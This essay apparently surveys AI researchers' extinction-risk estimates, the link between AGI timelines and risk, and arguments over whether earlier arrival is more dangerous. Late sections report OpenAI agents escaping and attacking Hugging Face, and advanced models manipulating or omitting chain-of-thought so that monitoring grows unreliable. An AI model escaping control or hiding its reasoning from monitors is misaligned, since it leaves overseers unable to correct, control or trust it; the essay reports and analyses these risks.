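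It is also unclear how many respondents had extinction in mind. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that some described other catastrophes in their written comments, and that researchers often seem more worried about problems short of extinction.

### Who answers a survey

Critics have suspected that the figures are high because worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paying people $50 each. In 2023, 15 percent of those it contacted responded. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment. Those who had thought about it a lot gave 9 percent. The difference could mean either that thinking about the danger makes people more worried or that worried people think about it more.

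A larger survey, by a team at University College London, seems to contradict these results. Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the more than 4,000 researchers who answered it are not very concerned. AI Impacts objects that the survey had a response rate of only 4 percent and that the team excluded about a fifth of the completed answers. But the results could both be right, because someone can see a 5 percent chance of extinction and worry more about something else. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 86 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the eleven dangers listed.

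Different audiences can give very different answers to almost the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers that attendees at a Harvard University event gave to a version of the first extinction question adapted by the organisers. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band and the mean was 50.5 percent. Comparing this with the researchers' 5 percent would suggest a tenfold rise in two years. AI did become much more capable in that time, and the paper mentions this as one possible reason for the gap, but it also notes that the audience had chosen to attend, the wording was slightly different, and people picked from bands instead of writing a number.

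### The missing survey of 2024

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. AlexChalk (2025) asked in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* for something more recent than the 2023 figures, and Katja Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. Later that year the FAQ still listed them as forthcoming, and by June 2026 a reader had quoted that line and commented "bump". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from April 2026, still cites the 2023 survey for researchers' timelines.

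Even if published now, the 2024 survey's results would provide little evidence of how reasoning models affected estimates, because the preview of o1 came out only in September 2024. Respondents had known reasoning models for less than four months, if at all, and useful agents came later still. The survey could show whether the fall in the mean continued, and it could supply a second figure for the 100-year question if AI Impacts kept that wording. Somebody would have to ask the same questions again in 2026 to find out how o1 and its successors affected researchers' estimates.

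The reported results of a late 2026 survey concern policy rather than risk estimates. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers who took part favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35 percent of respondents told AI Impacts that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent chose faster progress. The difference may reflect a real change of mood, but the surveys asked different people different questions. A researcher can also come to support a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks, or because one now looks politically possible, without thinking extinction any more likely.

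### The safety leaders of 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed the people who were about to attend. The summit is a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism holds for leaders in the field. Among the 59 people who allowed the organisers to publish their answers, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine people gave 70 percent or more.

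The question did not specify AI as the cause, so these figures are not strictly P(doom) estimates. One respondent thought outright extinction would be fairly hard to cause and put most of the probability on indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also interpreted disempowerment differently. One did not count a future in which people are gone but human preferences still have a major influence. Another wondered how much most people control their own lives even today.

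The respondents' median year for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, which includes a lot of manual work. Several respondents said this made their dates later, one of them by one to three years.

The organisers gave no figures from an earlier summit, although they held one in 2023. The closest comparison from that year is the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, in which the 11 experts who were worried about AI ended with a median estimate of 20 percent for an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The summit's question had the same deadline but covered every cause, and its wording on disempowerment may be broader than the institute's definition. The respondents were also different, so a five-point difference is far too small to count as a rise.

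### What a correlation of −0.25 means

The summit survey is unusual because the same people gave both a date for AGI and a risk estimate. Those who named earlier years tended to name higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

Knowing when someone at the summit expects AGI barely helps in predicting their risk estimate. The square of the correlation is 0.0625, which means that about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates goes with the variation in dates. The risk estimates had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 24.2 percentage points, which falls to 24.2 × √(1 − 0.0625), or 23.4 points, after taking each person's AGI year into account.

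With only 59 people, the tendency could also be an accident of who answered. The usual way to check is to convert the correlation to a scale on which its random error is roughly normal, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert back:

artanh(−0.25) ≈ −0.255, with a standard error of 1/√(59 − 3) ≈ 0.134

−0.255 ± 1.96 × 0.134 ≈ −0.52 to +0.01

Converting back gives a 95 percent interval from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the data are consistent with a moderately strong negative link and, barely, with no link.

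A weak correlation can still go with a fairly steep slope. Half of the respondents chose AGI years between 2031 and 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of about 3.7 years. The best-fitting line would then rise by 0.25 × 24.2/3.7, or about 1.6 percentage points of risk, for each year sooner that a respondent expects AGI. That is between the slopes Lifland and Kokotajlo gave in 2022, when they estimated how their own risk figures would depend on the date. But the margin of error is wide, from zero to about three points a year.

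More importantly, the slope compares different people, so it doesn't show how one person's risk estimate changes when their timeline does. Suppose one attendee expects AGI in 2030 and puts the risk at 40 percent, while another expects it in 2038 and puts the risk at 20 percent. If both moved their dates three years earlier after trying a new coding agent but kept their risk estimates, the correlation would be unchanged. Something else could have produced the original difference, such as a belief that intelligence is easy to build and hard to control, or years spent among colleagues who hold both views. Kokotajlo and Lifland differ in the same way, since Kokotajlo gave earlier dates and higher risk figures.

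Who chooses to attend such a summit may also weaken the correlation. Someone who expects AGI only in 2070 will probably not make a career in AI safety unless they think it extremely dangerous, whereas someone who expects it in 2030 may join with a more moderate risk estimate. Late dates would then go with high risk estimates more often among attendees than among AI experts in general, which would partly hide any link between early dates and high risk. The correlation among all AI experts could therefore be stronger than −0.25.

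### The dispute over the guest list

A reader objected to the organisers' description of the respondents as leaders and key thinkers in the field. The reader argued that the summit invites people partly because they agree with a particular set of ideas, asks them to read memos by some of the most central figures behind those ideas, and then presents their poll answers as the views of the field's leaders. The reader guessed that these ideas make up roughly 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

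One of the organisers conceded that the guest list was selective but thought the memos had less influence than the reader supposed, because attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent and many people had probably filled in the survey before reading any. The complaint about memos was mainly about another result, that 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from seizing power with the help of AI, as several popular memos had recommended.

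A second critic named five groups with distinct views: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, PauseAI, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study how many AIs and institutions interact, and Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Inviting more of Yudkowsky's colleagues from the institute would raise the median risk estimate, while inviting more academics would lower it, judging by the AI Impacts surveys. More academics would also spread out the AGI dates, since half of the summit's fell within a five-year span and academics in 2023 expected AGI in about 2047.

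## Whether earlier arrival makes advanced AI more dangerous

Most researchers and forecasters who have compared early with late arrival think AGI would be more dangerous if it came sooner, though they disagree about how much. Some people at OpenAI have argued that an early arrival could be the safest. The correlation of −0.25 among the safety leaders can't show who is right, because it measures how opinions vary between people, not how the risk would change if AGI came sooner.

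### Less time to prepare

The most common argument is that researchers would have fewer years to learn how to control AI. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander's reply to a plan that OpenAI published in February 2023, illustrates this with Metaculus forecasts. In 2022 Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence in about 2043, and by early 2023 they expected it in 2031. Alexander suspected that they had overreacted, but if they were right, alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty. Critics of the AI companies call shortening this time "burning timeline". They argue that even a harmless chatbot does damage, because the research behind it brings dangerous systems closer.

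Governments would also have less time. Forethought, a research organisation, compares what might happen if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 case, it expects few industries outside software to have adopted AI widely, no major American government spending on AI safety research, and no binding international agreement on the most powerful systems. By 2035, officials and companies would have had about a decade to get used to today's kind of AI.

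Forethought also expects an early arrival to go with a fast takeoff, meaning a quick move from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software is the quickest of these to improve and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early takeoff would rely on it most. If each improvement turns out to be hard, advanced AI will arrive late and take off slowly.

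Developers plan to use weaker AI systems that they trust to monitor stronger ones, help train them and help protect important computers from attack. A fast takeoff is dangerous because this plan works less well if the stronger systems become far more capable than the weaker ones within a few months.

### Reasons to doubt that waiting helps

One reason Alexander is hopeful is that language models already understand a good deal about what people value. This is also Forethought's best reason to think an early arrival might be safer. If superintelligence comes soon, it will probably be developed from language models, whereas by 2045 researchers may have replaced them with something less familiar.

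The developers might also be worse if advanced AI arrives later. Many people who worry about AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, and Forethought expects them to lose influence as more competitors enter, governments take over projects or China takes the lead.

Extra years could also be partly wasted. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that alignment researchers have to experiment on existing AI, and their results may not carry over if the first superintelligence has a different design. Their work becomes more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because they can be more confident about which techniques will matter. A decade in which AI stagnates and then changes direction might therefore add much less safety than a decade of steady progress.

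None of this persuaded Forethought that early arrival is safer on balance, though it gives no probabilities of takeover for its three dates.

### OpenAI's "safest quadrant"

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by its chief executive Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one. The company would release successively stronger models, giving people time to learn what AI does and governments time to regulate it. In the forum copy, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman also divided possible futures into four, according to whether timelines are short or long and takeoff is slow or fast, and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the "safest quadrant" was short timelines with a slow takeoff.

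He preferred short timelines because they seemed "more amenable to coordination" and more likely to lead to a slow takeoff, since there would be less of a compute overhang. A compute overhang is existing computing power that nobody is using for AI yet. If chips keep improving while AI research lags, someone who later finds a better method can immediately apply it on a huge scale, and capabilities may jump. A slow takeoff gives people time to work out by experiment how to make the systems safe.

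So Altman was not claiming that less time is better in itself. If takeoff were equally slow either way, and rivals cooperated equally well, a later arrival would offer everything that an early one does and extra years besides. His argument is a trade of years before AGI for years during takeoff, when researchers can study systems that are actually dangerous. Suppose each year of waiting lowers the risk by *a* percentage points and each extra year of takeoff lowers it by *b*. Bringing AGI forward by *n* years in order to lengthen takeoff by *m* years reduces the risk only if

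b × m > a × n

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2022 forecasts imply that *a* is nearly two, and his estimates for Plan A imply that *b* is between 3.5 and 5.5. By these rough figures, takeoff would have to last roughly four to six years longer to make up for AGI arriving ten years sooner. This understates the time needed, because extra time accounts for only part of Plan A's benefit.

### Replies to OpenAI

Alexander guessed at the fuller reasoning behind OpenAI's position, though he had not asked the company, and described three arguments. The first is that a careful company two years ahead of its careless rivals can pause for two years without falling behind, and should save that pause until AI is dangerous enough to be worth studying. The second, the overhang argument, is that if researchers find the easy improvements now, an AI somewhat cleverer than people will not be able to find them all at once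 and make itself vastly cleverer before anybody notices. The third is that a frightening accident might unite the world against the danger, and that it would be better for this to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before.

Alexander was sceptical of all three arguments, because each assumes that going fast now really gives a company more time later, that a little time later is worth a lot of time now, and that everybody behaves well at the critical moment. On the first assumption, he noted that leads in AI had not lasted. DeepMind thought it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI caught up, and Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. On the second, the alignment researchers he talked to said they already had plenty of work to do on existing models. One of them thought the case for speed had made sense five years earlier,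 when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

He also argued that a real gradualist would release one model, wait for society to adapt and researchers to learn what they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and it was about to announce GPT-4.

A reader of the forum copy called OpenAI's claim "not completely crazy" and had once changed their mind a good deal after hearing that short timelines might make coordination easier. But the reader thought short timelines could help only if OpenAI was trying to coordinate, and that the release of ChatGPT had both shortened timelines and intensified the race. The reader also suspected that Altman had found the argument after deciding what he wanted to do.

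The events of 2026 partly test the argument about accidents. According to Kahn, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models after its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Within weeks, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. The accident therefore prompted a response but did not stop the company for long.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, defended speed on different grounds. He wrote that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences, presumably including defences against other people's AI. He added that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He now seems to want the coordination that Altman expected short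 timelines to make easier.

### Does a pause store up a jump?

The overhang argument depends on what happens when a technology stops advancing while its main ingredient keeps improving. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for past cases in several hundred graphs of technological progress. A case counted only if something external, such as a war or a ban, stopped progress, the ingredient kept improving, and progress then quickly caught up with the old trend.

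The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Little happened until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Two years of very rapid progress followed, but the record did not quite return to its old trend and soon stalled again. Few people spend much money on record-breaking cars, so somebody might have fitted a jet engine much earlier if the record had mattered more.

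AI Impacts concluded that catch-up growth after a pause is at least uncommon, and suggested several reasons. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and students lose interest in a banned field, and don't all come back. A pause in AI would also reduce demand for AI chips, so the chips would improve more slowly.

This is fairly good evidence against expecting a jump after a ban, but weaker evidence against Altman's argument, which also covers futures where AGI comes late because researchers are slow to find the right methods. AI Impacts set such cases aside, and one of them looks a lot like an overhang. The capacity of optical cables grew steadily, paused while engineers struggled to make three changes that would only work together, and then rose rapidly back to the old trend.

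An overhang can be dangerous even without a jump, because as computing power gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to build superintelligence, including some too small to have a safety team and too obscure for inspectors to notice. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives this as a reason for large companies to stay at the frontier of hardware, but warns that doing so would also leave less time for alignment and could easily increase the total risk.

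### What survival is worth at three dates

Concern about earlier arrival usually centers on AI takeover. Forethought also considered the future without a takeover, and estimated that it would be worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027. It made the estimate to decide where effort does the most good. By this estimate, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

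The method assumes that nearly all of the future's value lies in the chance of a "near-best" outcome, and that any one of several kinds of failure would rule that outcome out. Two researchers, Mia and Will, estimated the chance of avoiding each failure, assuming no takeover and none of the failures in the rows above it, and then multiplied those estimates together.

| Chance of | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
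|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered disease | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values having power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| People reflecting well and bargaining well with those who disagree | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
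| Product, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Dividing the 2035 products by the 2027 ones gives 1.29 for Mia and 1.54 for Will, which Forethought rounds to 30 to 50 percent. (Mia's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, so her advantage for 2035 over 2045 should be about 75 percent instead of the published 93.)

Forethought says the main reason 2027 scores lower than 2035 is the risk of extreme concentration of power, which it defines as fewer than 20 people controlling almost all the world's resources. That row alone adds only 5 percent to the value of the later date for Mia and 8 percent for Will, and the two bottom rows add more. But both researchers say a small group could hold most of the power without meeting the definition, and that this makes good values less likely to prevail, so concentration affects more than one row.

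Many people would count permanent rule by fewer than 20 people as an existential catastrophe, and the risk of it does not simply fall with time. Mia puts it at 24 percent for 2027, 20 percent for 2035 and 25 percent for 2045. On her figures the United States has an 85 percent chance of gaining a decisive lead in the 2027 case, and a 22 percent risk of a coup if it does. China has a 10 percent chance of gaining the lead, with a 50 percent risk of extreme concentration:

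(85% × 22%) + (10% × 50%) ≈ 24%

By 2045 the risk of an American coup falls to 7 percent, because a slower takeoff gives institutions more time to react, but China's chance of leading rises to 50 percent. So someone who includes dictatorship in P(doom) would see less benefit in waiting until 2045 than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about timelines and takeover.

Forethought called the work a rough research note and many of its inputs "illegible guesses". Before the exercise, the researchers had thought the future would probably be worth more on longer timelines. Afterwards, they wrote that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily make 2027 the best date. They considered the numbers less important than the general lesson that surviving may be worth more at some dates than at others.

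### Other dangers while the world waits

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also counts the risk that something else destroys humanity before superintelligence arrives. An aligned superintelligence could presumably prevent asteroid strikes, wars and epidemics, so each year without one leaves humanity exposed to them. The paper compares that yearly risk with the benefit of delay, using a guess that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point.

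Most of the other figures come from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which gives all natural dangers together about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century, and nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage about 1 in 1,000 each. With natural pandemics added, the total is about 0.003 percentage points a year, some 300 times less than the benefit of another year of alignment research. At that rate, waiting a thousand years would add about three percentage points of risk.

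New technologies change the comparison. Ord gave 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics this century, 1 in 30 for dangers nobody has foreseen and 1 in 50 for other man-made risks. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50) ≈ 8.4%

which is close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. Early superintelligence might help people get past these dangers, and people would then face one great risk instead of several in a row. The drawback is that bringing it forward takes time away from alignment.

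If the 8.4 percent were spread evenly over the century, each year of waiting would add less than 0.1 points of risk, still far less than the one point that research would remove. Scott Alexander guesses that a thirty-year pause would carry three risks of 5 percent each, or about half a point a year. Waiting would then be worthwhile only while a year of research removed more than that. The paper predicts that research will eventually have diminishing returns, so it does not recommend delaying for centuries.

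These other dangers affect the best date for superintelligence, but they don't count towards P(doom). A person could believe without contradiction that earlier AGI would raise P(doom) by five percentage points and still reduce the total risk to humanity.

### Heninger's "general factor of doom"

People who expect AGI soon often also expect a fast takeoff and think alignment is hard. In *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022), Jeffrey Heninger, then at AI Impacts, suggested that these beliefs may go together more because of temperament than because of evidence. He had read a survey in which climate experts who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts were more opposed than their colleagues to deliberately cooling the planet. He would have expected the opposite, and guessed that the experts first formed a general feeling of doom and then answered each question to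 match it.

Heninger listed nine questions about AI where the same might be happening, including when AGI will arrive, how fast takeoff will be, how hard it is to teach an AI values, whether small alignment failures will come before catastrophic ones, and how hard it is to enforce rules on AI research. Some of the answers should be linked, but it would be surprising if all of them were. Someone could reasonably think that AGI is easy to build and easy to align, or far off and almost impossible to align.

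He admitted that he had no good evidence, only a vague impression that people's answers were correlated. When he checked a few pairs of answers in the 2022 survey of AI researchers, including the chance of extinction through loss of control and the chance of human-level AI within ten years, they didn't look correlated. He doubted that he could infer much from this about AI safety researchers, the group he had in mind.

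Kokotajlo commented on the forum copy of Heninger's article that timelines, takeoff speed and P(doom) should be heavily correlated, and that he was surprised they weren't more so. Early AGI and a fast takeoff both leave less time to prepare and to correct mistakes. He also described two opposite links between timelines and takeoff speed. For any given difficulty of building AGI, a slower takeoff brings it sooner, because useful AI exists earlier and speeds up research. But nobody knows the difficulty, and if AGI is easy to build, it will probably come both early and suddenly. Kokotajlo thought this second effect was stronger.

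This also helps explain why Altman and Forethought seem to contradict each other about takeoff. A company that decides to work faster doesn't make AGI easier to build, so it might get an early arrival and a slow takeoff, as Altman hoped. A forecaster who learns that AGI is coming sooner has also learned that it is probably easier to build than it looked, which makes a faster takeoff more likely. Early arrival can therefore be reassuring when a company plans for it but alarming when forecasters learn to expect it, and risk estimates mostly change in response to what forecasters learn.

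Richard Korzekwa, another commenter, partly defended Heninger. He argued that the belief that ordinary research will stumble into AGI with little warning could explain why someone expects it early, expects a fast takeoff and thinks both alignment and coordination are hard. But he didn't think it could explain why the same person is often sure that frightening accidents won't change anyone's behaviour, that someone will fund AGI heavily despite serious efforts to prevent it, or that computing power will keep getting cheaper at the usual rate. Kokotajlo broadly agreed that these beliefs should be only mildly related to timelines and suggested testing how strongly people link them. A third commenter, leogao, didn't find linked answers suspicious, since many of the questions test the same underlying picture of AI in different ways.

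If Heninger is right about some people, their conditional risk estimates are poor evidence that timing matters, because a bad mood could have produced both the early date and the high risk. A better test is whether such a person's risk estimate changes after news about dates alone. Someone who expects AGI sooner after seeing a new coding agent has reason to think researchers will have less time, but no obvious reason to become gloomier about how governments respond to accidents.

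### When one piece of news changes both

Reasoning models and agents gave people information about both when AGI might arrive and how hard it might be to align. Suppose someone put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 40 percent and the risk if it came at 30 percent, for a total risk of 12 percent by that year. A new model might then convince them that AGI by 2040 is 80 percent likely, but that the risk if it comes is only 15 percent because the model is easier to supervise than they had feared. Their total would still be 12 percent. If the model had been harder to supervise and they had raised their estimate of that risk to 40 percent, the total would have risen to 32 percent.

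Two reports that OpenAI published on the same day in September 2026 contain both kinds of evidence. The company reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of work by agents for every day of human work, and that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. This suggests earlier AGI, but it is also mildly reassuring because agents that can do research can help with alignment. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* makes this help part of the company's strategy, stating that its researchers will need AI systems to make fast and deep progress on alignment. People also still chose the priorities, and they usually had to step in at least once when agents completed a task of four to eight hours.

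Reasoning models let developers look for misbehaviour in a new way, by reading the chain of thought (CoT), the steps a model writes out as it works. Pachocki's post gave alarming evidence that this monitoring is becoming less reliable as the models improve. He reported that advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate these steps, and that models can sometimes finish complex tasks without writing any. He concluded that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", and expected progress to depend more and more on whether companies can trust their monitoring.

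Agents that do alignment research are much less reassuring if nobody can tell whether they are doing it honestly. OpenAI acknowledged that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that improves itself without people.

Neither finding shows whether AGI would be safer in 2028 or in 2038. They might change a person's risk estimates for both dates without necessarily changing the difference between them. A writer for The Deep Dish, a personal blog, reports that their P(doom) "dropped off a cliff" in the same years that AI capabilities grew rapidly. The writer credits counterarguments to the case for doom, so the drop isn't evidence that a shorter timeline reassured them.

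### Forecasts of a sudden acceleration

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what would happen if AI began to speed up its own development. They defined a threefold acceleration as a two-year period, before 2029, with as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute accounts for both computing power and more efficient methods. For example, it grows fourfold if a new model uses twice the computing power and its methods need only half as much for the same result.

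The median expert gave such an acceleration a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. The two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5 and 18 percent, when they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. But they disagreed about the consequences. The organisers asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use halving or doubling within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For each event, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent.

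Experts and superforecasters both thought the events significantly more likely if AI progress accelerated threefold or even tenfold, and their estimates rose by similar proportions. The gap between them remained because multiplying a very small probability by a modest number leaves it very small. If acceleration doubled every estimate, an expert would go from 20 percent to 40 percent and a superforecaster from 0.4 percent to 0.8 percent. Experts generally assumed that AGI would have arrived if progress accelerated that much. Superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

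The pilot's results are in the same direction as those of the institute's larger 2026 panel, whose experts thought a catastrophe was about five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress. But the pilot had only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and an unprecedented change in energy use isn't necessarily a catastrophe. The acceleration also had to happen before 2029, so the answers can't separate the danger of AI arriving early from the danger of it improving fast.
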